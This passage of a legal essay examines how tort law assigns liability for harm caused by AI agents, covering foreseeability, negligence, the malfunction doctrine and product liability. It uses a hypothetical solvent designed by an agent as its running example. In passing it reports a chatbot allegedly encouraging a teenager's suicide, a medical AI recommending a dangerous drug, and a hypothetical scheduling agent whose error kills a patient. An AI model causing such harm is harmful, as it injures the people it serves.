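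In 71 of the 97 cases where a juror had blamed the AI, at least part of its share went to the victim or the user once the AI was removed. If jurors had treated the AI like an employee, its whole share might have gone to the company that deployed it. The 71 cases include any in which the juror scaled up everyone else's share. After allowing for scaling, the number was 26 of 95. One juror first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Without the AI, the same juror assigned 25% to the victim and 30% to the deployer.

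Under the usual American rule of comparative negligence, that victim would lose a quarter of the compensation instead of a tenth. Under the stricter rule of contributory negligence, a victim with any fault at all gets nothing. Nguyen and colleagues had no comparison group that divided the fault twice with the AI still included, so some of the change may just reflect people answering differently the second time. Still, few jurors seem likely to conclude that nobody is liable because the machine did it. The greater danger for the solvent worker is that a jury that partly blames the agent will assign some of the missing fault to her.

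### The responsibility gap and the replies to it

The philosophers' version of the problem is harder to answer than the lawyers' version because it doesn't depend on any link between blame and credit. Matthias's responsibility gap, as Mukherjee and Chang describe it, arises when a machine's learning takes its actions beyond the foreseeable scope of its design. The manufacturer is hard to hold responsible because it could not have foreseen the action, and the user is excused because they could not control it. People ordinarily require foresight and control before they blame someone, so if both really are missing, saying that nobody needed to conceive the output doesn't solve the problem.

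One reply is that responsibility can rest on an earlier decision. People blame a drunk driver who passes out at the wheel and hits someone, even though he had no control over the car by then, because he chose to drive. Similarly, a developer had control over whether to train and release a system whose behaviour it could not fully predict, and the firm had control over whether to sell what the system designed.

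Tracing works only if the person could partly foresee the danger when making the earlier choice. The driver knew that drunk people crash. A developer that releases a general model knows, as Abungu says, that the model will do some things nobody specified, but this is less specific than knowing that it will design a chemical that damages nerves. Tracing therefore narrows the gap but doesn't close it. How much of the gap remains depends on how broadly one describes the danger the developer had to foresee, and on whether the developer made any effort to look for it.

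Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, doubts the premise that human control has gone. She objects to calling AI systems "autonomous" and "unpredictable", as she finds the European Union's policy papers doing throughout. In her view, a system that does a task without a person stepping in is automated, and somebody had to plan and configure it first. She wants lawyers to call such harm *AI-mediated*, meaning that it comes from human decisions through an AI system. She holds that control remains with people but is scattered among the many who chose the data, designed the model, tested it and put it to use.

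If Kim is right, what looks like a gap is often a problem of causation, which courts have handled before. She describes two methods. A court can hold a defendant fully liable if the defendant more likely than not caused the loss, or it can make each defendant pay in proportion to the likelihood that they caused it. If there is a 30% chance that the developer's mistake caused the worker's injury, the developer pays nothing under the first method and 30% of the damages under the second. Kim wants lawyers to try these tools before reinventing tort law. She also warns that talk of autonomous machines can mislead a judge into overlooking a human cause.

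Some of Kim's technical case is out of date. She wrote that developers build most applications for specific tasks, and that large language models only generate likely sequences of words. That poorly describes an agent that can search a literature, run simulations and design a compound. She also stresses that machine-learning systems are deterministic, meaning that the same input under exactly the same conditions gives the same output. But this doesn't make them predictable, since the only way to learn what a model will do with a new input is usually to run it. Her legal argument still holds because it depends only on people having decided how to train the model, how much to test it and when to sell it. It doesn't show that every harm was foreseeable to at least one of those people, and Kim says that lawyers still have to work out what reasonable foreseeability means for AI.

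The opposite failure is for blame to land on the wrong person instead of on nobody. Madeleine Elish named this the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash. Mukherjee and Chang illustrate it with a Tesla driver who pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter after a fatal crash that occurred while he was using Autopilot. The jurors who moved the AI's fault to users and victims did something similar. Anyone who replies to Matthias that there is always a human to hold responsible has to make sure that human could have done something about the harm.

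### One principle for credit and harm

Mukherjee and Chang, writing three years after Kim, disagree with her about how much difference an AI system makes. Kim thinks investigators can often trace a harm back through the people involved if developers keep proper records. Mukherjee and Chang think human and machine contributions can become so entangled that no record will separate them, and that any rule requiring a court to separate them will then fail. They propose a single principle for copyright, patent and tort, which they call *functional equivalence*. Under this principle, if reasonable record-keeping can't show who contributed what, the law should treat the human and AI contributions as equivalent and no longer depend on where the output came from.

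In copyright, courts would presume that the person who directed the work is its author. She would have to keep her prompts and edits and certify that she had reviewed the result. Clear evidence that the machine had worked alone would rebut the presumption. In patent law, the inventors would be the people who directed the AI-assisted search, checked the result and made it work, even if the AI supplied the crucial insight. This would require amending the statute. In tort, liability would fall on whoever had the most control over the risk beforehand. Developers in dangerous fields would be strictly liable, organisations that deploy AI systems would face wider liability, and no-fault schemes would compensate people for smaller and more widespread harms.

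Mukherjee and Chang thus accept a link between credit and blame, but they use it to argue the opposite of what the firm's lawyers argue. They reject a free-standing property right in AI outputs partly because it would separate ownership from responsibility, leaving it unclear who must warn customers or recall a product. Under their scheme, the firm could have its patent, but it could not then tell the worker that nobody was responsible for the solvent.

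It is less clear that they have found a single principle. In patent law they look for the person who directed and verified the work, who in the solvent case is probably a chemist. In tort they look for whoever could best have managed the risk, which might be the firm or the developer. The two rules are alike mostly in not requiring anyone to establish where an idea originated, and that matters much more for patents than for injuries. A patent applicant has to show whose idea the compound was, while the worker has to show that the firm failed to take reasonable care and that this failure led to her injury. She can do both without knowing whether a chemist or an agent first thought of the compound.

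Entanglement could still weaken her case if she sued several parties and could not show whose failure caused the harm. Mukherjee and Chang go further and describe an "enterprise responsibility gap", in which an organisation profits from an AI system and escapes liability for it. They reason that an employer answers for its employees' wrongs, but an AI system is not a person and so cannot be an employee. That rules out one kind of claim, but the organisation could still be sued for its own carelessness in choosing, testing or supervising the system. They also acknowledge that US anti-discrimination law already holds employers liable for biased hiring software that somebody else built.

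### When a programmer's knowledge stands in for the program's

Courts have had to decide how to apply laws that require a mental state when only software was involved. The leading example is *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a contract dispute decided by the Singapore Court of Appeal. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 its staff changed some passwords and forgot to update a program that fetched prices from other markets, and the exchange ran short of orders. Quoine's system wrongly flagged two customers as unable to cover their loans and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. One of the few remaining sellers was B2C2, a trading firm whose software had a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate. The programs made 13 trades at or just below that price. Quoine cancelled them the next day, and B2C2 sued.

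Quoine argued that the trades were void for mistake. In Singapore that defence requires the other side to have actually known of the mistake or, under a more flexible rule, to have had reason to know of it and to have behaved unconscionably. No human at B2C2 knew the trades were happening. The majority decided that what mattered was what the programmer of B2C2's software knew, from the time he wrote it until the trades took place. Commentators had objected that a programmer can't know about a mistake that nobody has made yet. The judges answered that "Programmers are not expected to be prophets" and that he need only have known of the *type* of mistake. They asked whether, when he set the fallback price, he knew or had reason to know that only a mistaken person would ever accept it, and whether he meant to profit from that.

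The judges found that the programmer had not known what would happen, because he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events". He had chosen the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Quoine had therefore broken its contract by cancelling the trades.

The case falls between the two fields. The judges considered what a particular person had in mind, as a patent examiner does, but they accepted knowledge of a general kind, which is closer to negligence. They continued the inquiry even though no human was involved at the crucial moment. But their test was demanding, and the programmer's lack of foresight decided the outcome. Judge Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had actually happened. The answer was obvious, since the programmer emailed Quoine the next morning about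 a "Major Quoine database breakdown". "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", Mance wrote, and people who use them do not agree to be bound by every malfunction.

It is uncertain how far the majority's method extends to trained models. The Singapore Court of Appeal called B2C2's software deterministic, meaning that the same input always gave the same output and that the software did only what its programmer had told it to do. A hand-written trading program has both properties, but a trained model can have the first without the second. The judges could ask why B2C2's programmer had typed in the number 10, but nobody at the firm or the developer typed in the solvent. The trial judge had left such systems for a later case, saying that a computer of that kind might "have a mind of its own".

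Another part of the ruling is easier to apply to trained models. The judges said it would be wrong to ignore what people learn after starting a program if they discover the problem and let it continue to profit from it. If the firm heard in the third month that the solvent was damaging gloves but kept selling it until the eighth, what it knew when it typed the request would hardly matter.

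## How negligence law treats harms nobody pictured

The Singapore judges asked what a particular programmer had known. In negligence cases, judges ask instead what a reasonable person would have expected, and they have long disagreed about how closely the expected harm must resemble the harm that occurred.

### Three cases about unexpected accidents

Helen Palsgraf was standing on a railway platform when two guards, helping a man onto a moving train, knocked loose the parcel he was carrying. It was small and covered in newspaper, so the guards could not tell that it contained fireworks. The fireworks exploded when the parcel fell on the rails, and the shock threw down some scales at the other end of the platform, which hit her. In *Palsgraf v Long Is. R.R. Co*, Cardozo (1928) held for the majority of New York's highest court that she had no claim against the railroad. The guards might have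 wronged the parcel's owner, but nothing about the parcel suggested any danger to someone standing so far away. "The risk reasonably to be perceived defines the duty to be obeyed," he wrote. The railroad had therefore breached no duty to Palsgraf, and the question of proximate cause never arose.

Judge Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes a duty of care to the world at large. He argued that anyone injured by a careless act may sue, even if nobody could have foreseen the injury, as long as the carelessness was its proximate cause. The disagreement affects whether a judge or a jury decides the case.

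Cardozo rejected Palsgraf's claim because she stood outside the group of people at risk. His reasoning doesn't protect defendants from every freak accident. He said that someone who releases a destructive force may be liable even if it takes an unexpected path, and needn't have had notice of the exact way an accident would happen. The solvent worker has a stronger case than Palsgraf, since the people who handle a solvent are the first people a careless solvent maker endangers.

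In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), an Australian case that went to the Privy Council in London, the type of damage was unexpected. A ship's crew carelessly let furnace oil spill into Sydney Harbour, and it drifted to a wharf where men were welding. The oil predictably fouled the slipways, but later it also caught fire and badly damaged the wharf. The trial judge had found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water, and the Privy Council held that they were not liable for the fire. It rejected the rule in *Polemis* (1921), which Andrews had endorsed in his dissent, that a careless person is liable for all the direct results, foreseeable or not.

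Two years later the House of Lords decided *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Post Office workers had left a manhole open in an Edinburgh street, covered by a tent and surrounded by paraffin lamps. Two boys went in, a lamp fell down the hole, and the paraffin vapour exploded. One of the boys fell in and was severely burned. A reasonable worker would have expected a child to burn himself on a lamp, but not to set off an explosion. The Lords ruled for the boy because burns were the type of injury to expect, even though they happened in an unexpected way.

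Under these two rulings, a defendant must have been able to foresee the type of harm, but need not have been able to foresee how it happened. A court can define the type broadly or narrowly, however, and its choice can decide the case. The wharf's owner would have won if the Privy Council had described the harm as damage to a wharf from spilled oil, and the boy would have lost if the House of Lords had described his as injury by explosion. It may have helped the boy that he suffered a bodily injury, whereas the wharf's owner lost property. Abungu cites *Hughes* among several cases in which British judges used standards that favour people with personal injuries.

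### How the description of a harm can decide the case

American juries consider foreseeability twice, and they are supposed to describe the harm more broadly the first time, at the breach stage. There they look at the whole range of dangers that the defendant's conduct created. In an example Abungu borrows from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, two friends drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox, and the other hits a parked car and kills two teenagers. They are equally negligent because each exposed other people to the same dangers.

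At the proximate cause stage, jurors pay more attention to what happened to this particular plaintiff. A Connecticut court asked whether the injury was "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk". A plaintiff can lose because the chain of events was too strange, but courts have accepted some very strange chains. In one case, a collision sent a railway engine round a circular track until it struck a passenger in a second crash. In another, a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while workers were removing the taxi. The judges called both injuries foreseeable. Nobody could have predicted either sequence, so the judges must have meant that a broader kind of harm was foreseeable, such as the injuries that crashes cause.

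In the solvent case, a description between the worker's broad one and the firm's narrow one is that a new solvent got through a user's gloves. A careful solvent maker would probably have thought of that.

A sensible way to choose among the three is to look at the precaution the firm skipped. If a careful maker would have tested the solvent with common kinds of glove, the test would be meant to catch any solvent that gets past gloves, whatever the chemistry. The worker's injury then falls within the risk that made the test necessary, even though nobody knew about the lining. But courts have a good deal of freedom here. Abungu warns that one judge could find an AI accident readily foreseeable while another treats the same accident as an outlier.

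### How US states differ on duty

The choice of description matters most at the duty stage, because a judge who finds no duty can dismiss the claim before any jury hears it. Cardi reviewed the case law of every US jurisdiction in a 2011 study, which Abungu considers still largely accurate. Nearly all courts used foreseeability to decide duty, and many called it the most important factor. They disagreed about what had to be foreseeable. Some asked about the harm, some about harm to this plaintiff and some about the risk, while others referred only to foreseeability in general. Most examined the facts of the individual case. Only a handful consistently asked whether the defendant's conduct created some general range of harm, leaving the plaintiff's own injury for later.

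Arizona and Wisconsin have removed foreseeability from the duty stage. Supporters argue that judges often misuse the concept there, and that it depends on facts a jury should weigh. New Mexico and Kentucky have since followed, Kentucky mainly because judges had been too quick to grant defendants summary judgment, a ruling without a trial.

Abungu distinguishes three other approaches. Oregon courts in effect presume that the harm was foreseeable and proceed with the case. Iowa and Nebraska courts also start by presuming a duty, but a defendant can defeat the presumption with strong reasons of policy or principle. New York courts look closely at the circumstances, including the relationship between the parties and how the risk arose. The solvent worker's case could therefore reach a jury in Oregon but fail in New York on the same facts, without anyone considering whether the firm was careful.

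### The cost of checking for harms nobody has listed

If there is a duty, the next question is whether the defendant took reasonable care. Judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a comparison in a 1947 shipping case. A precaution is due if its cost, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Jurors seldom see this formula. Under California's standard instruction, which *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* quotes, they decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted. But the formula helps show why the description of a harm matters so much.

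Suppose a general programme of safety checks on new solvents would cost the firm $100,000 a year, and a serious injury would cost $5 million. Suppose also that the chance of a solvent reacting with this one brand of glove lining is 0.01% a year. The expected loss from that reaction is 0.0001 × $5 million, or $500 a year. No reasonable firm would spend $100,000 to avoid a $500 loss, so the firm did nothing wrong by skipping the checks if the risk is described this narrowly.

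But the lining is only one way for a new solvent to hurt somebody. It might react with another brand, give off a toxic vapour when warm, or leave a residue that irritates the lungs. Suppose there are 400 such routes to a serious injury, each independent and with a 0.01% chance per year. The chance that none of them occurs in a year is 0.9999 to the power of 400, or about 96.1%, so the chance that at least one occurs is about 3.9%, and the expected loss is about $196,000. The checks are now worth nearly twice what they cost, even though each route is as unlikely as before and nobody has predicted which one will cause the injury.

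This argument works only if the checks protect against at least most of the class of harms. A test that covers a single glove lining still saves only about $500. In the example, the programme would have to prevent slightly more than half of the routes to pay for itself. The routes' independence also matters, because if they all depended on the same hidden flaw and always occurred together, the chance of an injury would be back to 0.01%.

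A firm can do this calculation even though it can't count routes to harm that nobody has thought of, because it can estimate the total risk from experience. If roughly one in 25 comparable solvents seriously injured somebody each year, the firm would know the overall risk without being able to name a single mechanism. For AI agents, records of what earlier agents have done are therefore likely to be more useful in court than anyone's ability to explain the latest one.

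*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) applies Hand's test to the decision to rely on an agent. No amount of training makes a system perfect, and relying on one may be reasonable if further training or human oversight would cost far more than the improvement is worth. Herbosch adds that the harm from an error depends on the setting. A tool that wrongly flags a healthy patient's scan causes an unnecessary follow-up, but one that misses a tumour can cause serious harm, so a developer of medical tools should usually work harder to prevent missed diagnoses.

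### The argument that foreseeability fails for AI

Some scholars think that none of this will work for AI. Curtis Karnow argued in 1996 that the usual search for a foreseeable cause would fail once networks of software agents behaved in ways nobody could predict. Yavar Bathaee revived the argument for machine learning in 2018. According to Abungu's summary, Bathaee points out that models find patterns in huge datasets, devise solutions that people find unintuitive and weigh more variables than anyone can visualise. He asks how the law can expect a "reasonable person" to foresee what a system will do if the people who built it can't.

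Herbosch replies that negligence requires only that the *category* of harm be foreseeable, and everyone knows that AI agents make errors. He thinks it's usually easy to anticipate the results of those errors too, such as a wrong analysis from a diagnostic tool or a collision caused by a self-driving car. Relying on an AI system is then much like taking any other risk, and the question is whether the risk was reasonable.

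Part of his reply is out of date. He assumed that current systems are "weak" AI, limited to specific tasks with dangers that are easy to identify, and he conceded that a future "strong" AI might make even the category of harm unpredictable. General-purpose agents now search literature, write software and design chemicals, so they could cause a much wider range of harms. But a wider range doesn't make those harms unforeseeable. A company that releases an agent able to design chemicals has reason to expect chemical injuries. It may have no idea which precaution to take, though, and that is a better objection to using negligence law than unpredictability as such.

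Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for advanced AI, has made this objection. In his earlier work, as Abungu reports it, Weil urged courts to hold developers liable at the proximate cause stage if the developers could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if not the specific harm. He is more pessimistic in a July 2026 manuscript, where he writes that negligence has "no purchase" on harm from emergent behaviour that current science cannot predict or prevent, because a court cannot name a precaution the developer should have taken.

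Ketan Ramakrishnan, the Yale law professor who wrote *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a court can treat releasing a model as the careless act. In 2014 a Pennsylvania court said that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In an English case from 1951, Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket on a ground at all if they can't do so without creating a substantial risk. Similarly, a developer that can't make its model safe may have a duty not to release it yet.

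Ramakrishnan also looked for cases in which an AI developer had argued that a model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. The developers said instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. OpenAI, for example, faces a suit over the death by suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager whom its chatbot allegedly encouraged, and answered that it had tested the model thoroughly before release. Its lawyers had good reason to avoid the other defence, since a company that admits it released a dangerous model without being able to reduce the danger risks punitive damages. These are early cases and mostly concern chatbots, so developers may yet try the argument, which so far has come mainly from scholars.

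Weil also worries about proof. Even if a developer should have tested more, the plaintiff has to show that more testing would have prevented her injury, which may be very hard when nobody can trace what happened inside the model. Ramakrishnan responds that courts often relax this requirement. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is wrongful because it makes a certain type of accident more likely, and an accident of that type then happens, a jury may find that the act caused the accident. In a 1962 case, a ship's captain refused to turn back for a sailor last seen more than five hours earlier. Nobody could prove that a search would have saved him, but the court made the shipowner pay full damages. These rulings would also help the solvent worker, who could show that the firm should have tested its solvent with gloves, but perhaps not that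 it would have chosen her brand.

### Users who cannot tell when an AI system is wrong

A broad description of harm doesn't solve every problem. In *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, Selbst (2020) considers doctors, financial advisers and others who use AI to help them make decisions. He distinguishes systems that copy human abilities from systems that exceed them. If a self-driving car's camera system mistakes a bus for a crosswalk, anyone watching can see the mistake. But when a medical tool finds patterns no doctor can see, an excellent recommendation and a disastrous one may look equally odd to the doctor.

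The doctor knows that some of the tool's recommendations will be wrong, so errors are foreseeable in Herbosch's sense, but she can't avoid them by paying closer attention. Selbst argues that the idea of breaching a duty of care makes sense only if some level of care would have prevented the harm, and that no theory of negligence imposes liability otherwise. He expects that AI may reduce the total number of injuries while leaving the people it does injure unable to recover damages from the user.

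He overstates how often this happens. His own sources include reports that IBM's Watson recommended a drug that could worsen bleeding for a cancer patient with severe bleeding, an error a competent doctor would catch. Users can also test many outputs before acting on them. The solvent firm couldn't tell from the agent's report that the compound would react with a glove lining, but it could have tested a small batch on some gloves. The problem is most serious when a user must act at once or can't check the output independently, as may happen with a treatment recommendation in an emergency.

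Herbosch suggests that courts can then look at the user's earlier decisions. A hospital may be negligent if it buys a tool that is plainly unsuitable, keeps using it after repeated failures, or fails to supervise it where supervision is practical. He thinks it is generally more careful to choose a system that can explain its results. But he accepts that people lose concentration when they watch a machine do routine work for hours, and start to ignore its warnings when they must constantly override them. He would slightly relax the standard of care for such users.

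This helps a patient whose hospital chose badly, but not one whose hospital chose the best tool available, supervised it properly and still ran into one of its rare errors. Selbst also doubts that courts will quickly work out what counts as careful use, because developers keep their systems secret and replace them so often. Patients who can't recover damages from the hospital will have to claim against the developer.

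### Abungu's case for a broader duty

Abungu wants to make it easier to sue developers because, he argues, they cause most of their systems' unpredictability themselves. He bases this claim on the engineering idea of *abstraction*, which means describing a component only by its inputs, its outputs and how the two are related. The designer of a coffee machine treats water and beans as inputs and coffee as the output, and leaves out where the beans come from. Similarly, the developer of a deep learning model sets an objective without specifying how the model should reach it. Abungu thinks that developers who make this choice to improve performance should not be able to use the resulting unpredictability as a defense.

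One objection is that AI companies spend heavily on making their models easier to interpret. He replies that they are trying late to repair a problem they treat as secondary. This seems a little unfair, since a late repair can still prevent injuries, and a jury might reasonably count it as evidence of care. He has a better answer to the objection that the whole industry builds models this way. Courts have held that an entire industry's custom can fall short of reasonable care.

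His proposal covers only suits against developers for personal injuries caused by agents that carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight. He singles out personal injury because tort law has long protected people's bodies more strongly than their money. When deciding whether the developer owed a duty of care, judges would treat any personal injury from the misuse, misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended) or malfunction of its agent as foreseeable. The plaintiff would not have to trace the injury to a particular design choice. Juries would still decide breach and proximate cause from the facts.

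Abungu's main example is a hospital that uses an agent to schedule treatments and assign operating rooms. The agent wrongly moves a critical heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. In a state like New York, the developer could argue that no reasonable developer could have anticipated the interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data that caused the mistake. If the judge agreed, the case would end. In a state like Iowa, the developer might argue that the social value of AI in healthcare outweighs the case for a duty. Under Abungu's rule, the first argument would fail because the death falls within the general category. The second would fail because he would allow policy exceptions only in extraordinary circumstances, such as a threat to national security. The case would go on, and the developer could still win by showing that it had designed and tested the agent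 with reasonable care.

His example is an easy one for him. Anyone who builds software to decide which patients have surgery first should expect that a wrong decision could kill someone, and many judges would say so without a new rule. The solvent case is harder. If the worker sued the company that trained the underlying model, she would have to say whether her injury came from misuse, misalignment or malfunction. The agent found a cheap solvent, as the firm had asked, and the firm used it for an ordinary purpose. She could argue that this was misalignment because nobody intended a solvent that damages nerves, but by that reasoning almost any bad result would count as misalignment.

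Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, who are otherwise among Abungu's allies, argue that liability for unforeseeable harm cannot make anyone more careful, because people can't take precautions against something they can't foresee. They also think it unfair to demand this of people. Abungu replies that foreseeability would still matter at later stages of the case, that giving injured people a hearing is also important, and that a broader duty might encourage general precautions, such as more transparent models. The example of the 400 routes supports this last reply, because a general check can be worthwhile even when no single danger would justify it. But the class of harm in that example was foreseeable. Esper and Keating are still right about a harm that falls outside every class a developer could have expected.

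Abungu considers the objection that his rule would discourage innovation. He answers that it applies to a small subset of AI uses and that careful developers could still defend themselves before a jury. The first point will weaken as agents take over more work, and the second leaves out the cost of getting to a jury, which even a blameless developer has to pay. Ramakrishnan worries more about this cost. He thinks judges may sometimes need to dismiss claims early, including for lack of a duty, so that fear of litigation doesn't keep developers from releasing useful abilities. Both scholars think negligence law should govern AI, but they disagree about how readily a judge should stop a case at the first stage.

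### Malfunctions as evidence of carelessness

A plaintiff who establishes a duty of care still has to prove what the developer did wrong, and the developer usually understands its own methods far better than anyone else. Independent experts may be reluctant to testify against it. Ramakrishnan notes that many of these experts used to work for the leading AI companies, may still own shares in them, or depend on the companies for access to their models.

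He proposes a *malfunction doctrine* to deal with this. It builds on an old rule of evidence called *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". Under that rule, a jury may infer carelessness from the kind of accident that carelessness ordinarily causes. If an AI model behaves in a clearly flawed way, the plaintiff could take her case to the jury without further evidence of breach. The jury could find for her but would not have to. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful.

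Courts would need to define "malfunction", and Ramakrishnan offers two definitions that they could use separately or together. The first covers harmful behaviour that would be a crime or a deliberate civil wrong if a comparable human did it. The second covers behaviour that violates a clear expectation of safety held by users or third parties. A chatbot encouraging a user to commit suicide would meet either definition. He prefers this approach to strict liability partly because developers have more reason to be careful if they can avoid liability by proving they took care.

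One drawback of not requiring plaintiffs to prove carelessness is that they may not investigate it, so the public would learn less about how developers behave. Ramakrishnan thinks they would still have reason to look, because evidence of serious wrongdoing can increase damages. He also thinks it is wrong to make an injured person with a good claim conduct an expensive investigation for everyone else's benefit.

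He worries more that liability may discourage developers from investigating their own models. A company that tests its model for dangers creates a record that plaintiffs can use to show it knew about them. In principle, ignorance doesn't protect the company, because courts also ask what it *should* have known, but it may be very difficult to prove what a test would have revealed if nobody ran it. He therefore concludes that lawsuits after the event are not enough, and that governments or independent experts need the power to check how developers investigate risks beforehand.

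The malfunction doctrine would probably not help the solvent worker against the developer. The agent did nothing that would be a crime if a chemist did it, since chemists often propose compounds with unknown side effects. People's expectation that a solvent won't damage their nerves through their gloves applies to the solvent, not to the model that suggested it. Her better claim is against the firm, which had the compound for eight months and could have tested it at any time.

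## How product liability treats risks nobody knew of

If the worker brings a product liability claim instead of a negligence claim, she can in principle win even if the firm was careful. In the United States, she usually still has to argue about which risks the firm could have foreseen, because courts consider this for the kinds of defect that matter most here. European law is more favorable to injured people, but it usually excuses a maker if nobody at the time could have discovered the defect.

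### Manufacturing, design and warning defects

The American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and scholars, published the standard classification of product defects in 1998. A product has a *manufacturing defect* if it departs from its intended design, such as a bottle of solvent contaminated by a dirty tank at the plant. The maker is liable for such a defect however careful it was. A product has a *design defect* if the maker built it as intended, but a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks. It has a *warning defect* if the maker left out reasonable instructions or warnings that would have reduced its foreseeable risks.

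The worker's bottle contained exactly what the firm meant to sell, so she would have to claim a design or warning defect. Both definitions contain the word "foreseeable". The usual tests for these two defects are close to negligence, as *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* points out, even though lawyers call product liability strict. The two sides would probably repeat their dispute about how broadly to describe the harm.

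California law is more favorable to plaintiffs. Under the state's standard jury instruction on design defects, the plaintiff only has to show that the design was a substantial factor in harming her. The maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider how serious and how likely the harm was, and whether a safer design was feasible at the time. The instruction doesn't list the maker's knowledge as a factor, but the maker can argue that no safer design was feasible when nobody knew of the danger.

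Some courts use a *consumer-expectations test*, under which a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. This test comes closest to ignoring the maker's knowledge, because it depends on the user's expectations instead. It works badly for people who never chose the product. Ramakrishnan cites a case about a bomb made from a company's fertiliser. The court dismissed the victims' claim because they couldn't show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. Courts could apply the same reasoning to people hurt by someone else's use of an AI model.

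### An ability that every copy shares

Suppose a developer releases a model and users then find that it has a dangerous ability nobody set out to build. Every copy has the same weights and therefore the same ability. At first sight this rules out a manufacturing defect, since no copy differs from the others.

A plaintiff could argue that a model has a manufacturing defect if it doesn't behave the way its developer's published descriptions say it should, because it then departs from its intended design. If a court agreed, the developer would be liable whether or not anyone could have foreseen the behaviour. However, these descriptions state the developer's goals and don't specify a design that meets them. A car company wants its brakes to always stop the car in time, but a weak brake design is not a manufacturing defect just because it falls short of that goal. If courts accepted the argument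 for AI, almost every complaint about a model would become a manufacturing claim.

A design defect fits better, because the problem affects the whole product line. But nobody designed the ability. Ramakrishnan writes that a model's weights are "discovered rather than designed". A plaintiff can sometimes still identify a design choice, such as a standing instruction to please users. In other cases, her real complaint is that the developer tested the model too little or failed to monitor its use. Ramakrishnan thinks that asking jurors about "an alternative design" in those cases would confuse them.

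Catherine Sharkey, the most prominent defender of product liability for AI, replies that developers choose the training data, the settings and the tests, and that a plaintiff can cite those choices in a product claim. Ramakrishnan accepts this but thinks that focusing on the finished product distorts their importance. He is probably right about testing, which isn't part of a model's design in any ordinary sense. He may be too pessimistic about abilities, since a plaintiff can propose a safer design without understanding the weights, such as removing certain chemistry papers from the training data or adding a filter that blocks some answers. She would still have to explain why a developer would have thought of chemistry, so her claim would again depend on foreseeability.

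Adding a design claim can also weaken a plaintiff's negligence claim. In a 1998 case about the Chevrolet Blazer, a California court reasoned that General Motors could not have been negligent in designing the vehicle if the design was not defective. A jury that can't identify a defect in an AI model's design might therefore feel obliged to reject the negligence claim too, even if the developer's testing was poor.

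Warnings are least useful for an ability nobody has discovered, because the developer can't describe it. The developer could warn that the model may do things no one has tested, but that is true of every model, and users still wouldn't know what to avoid.

### Asbestos and infected blood

In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), asbestos workers and their families sued manufacturers for selling asbestos products without warnings. The manufacturers answered that nobody could have known of the danger at the time. The New Jersey Supreme Court rejected this defence. It reasoned that manufacturers could spread the cost of injuries through their prices, and that liability would encourage them to invest in safety research. It also doubted that jurors could work out what scientists might have discovered decades earlier.

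Two years later, in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), a drug case, the same court limited *Beshada* to its own circumstances and held that makers generally have to warn only of dangers they knew or should have known about. But it required the maker to prove that the information was unavailable.

The California Supreme Court took a similar view in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), another asbestos case, holding that a maker must warn of risks that were known or knowable given the best scientific knowledge available when it sold the product. The judges did not want to turn manufacturers into insurers. They maintained that the rule still differed from negligence, because a maker that knew of a risk can't defend itself by arguing that a reasonable company would have left it off the label. Most American courts also limit the duty to warn to known or knowable risks.

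The argument in *Beshada* about research applies fairly well to AI, since a developer largely decides how much anyone learns about its model before release. But Ramakrishnan warns that strict liability can also reward ignorance. He considers a developer choosing between publishing a model's weights and offering access only through its own servers, which can record use. If criminals later use the published version in a cyberattack, the victims may be unable to prove which model the criminals used. Choosing the riskier release method without good reason counts against the developer under negligence law but not under strict liability, so strict liability gives the developer more reason to choose the method that leaves no evidence.

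The most useful precedent for AI is the English case *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), in which more than a hundred people sued after catching hepatitis C from blood transfusions. The medical profession knew that a small percentage of donated blood carried the virus, but for most of the period when the claimants were infected, no test could identify the infected bags. The authority argued that it had no way of discovering the defect in any particular bag. Mr Justice Burton rejected this defence. He held that once a producer knows some of its products have a certain defect, it cannot avoid liability by showing that it couldn't tell which ones.

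AI developers are in much the same position, since they know several ways their models fail but can't tell beforehand which answer will hurt someone. Under Burton's reasoning, a developer could not escape liability by proving that nobody could have predicted the particular output if people already knew of that type of failure. The asbestos manufacturers, by contrast, said they had not known of the type of danger at all, which few AI developers could say about false information or bad advice.

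The comparison works best if a bag of blood corresponds to a single output, not to a copy of the model, because most bags were safe, whereas every copy of a model has the same hidden abilities. A court could treat the model as a uniform product with one flaw throughout, and the developer would then argue that the flaw itself was unknown. The outcome would depend largely on whether earlier models had shown the same type of flaw. The ruling is also only a trial judge's decision. In hip implant cases in 2016 and 2018, other English trial judges rejected Burton's view that a court should ignore whether the maker could have avoided the risk. However, they were discussing what makes a product defective, not the defence for undiscoverable defects.

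### The European directive of 2024

Burton was applying a European directive from 1985, which Britain had adopted while it was a member state. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces it for products marketed after 8 December 2026. The date was originally 9 December, which would have left products launched that day under neither directive, but a correction in May 2026 fixed this. Models already on sale when the new rules take effect remain under the old ones, but if a developer substantially modifies a model after that, the new rules will probably apply to it.

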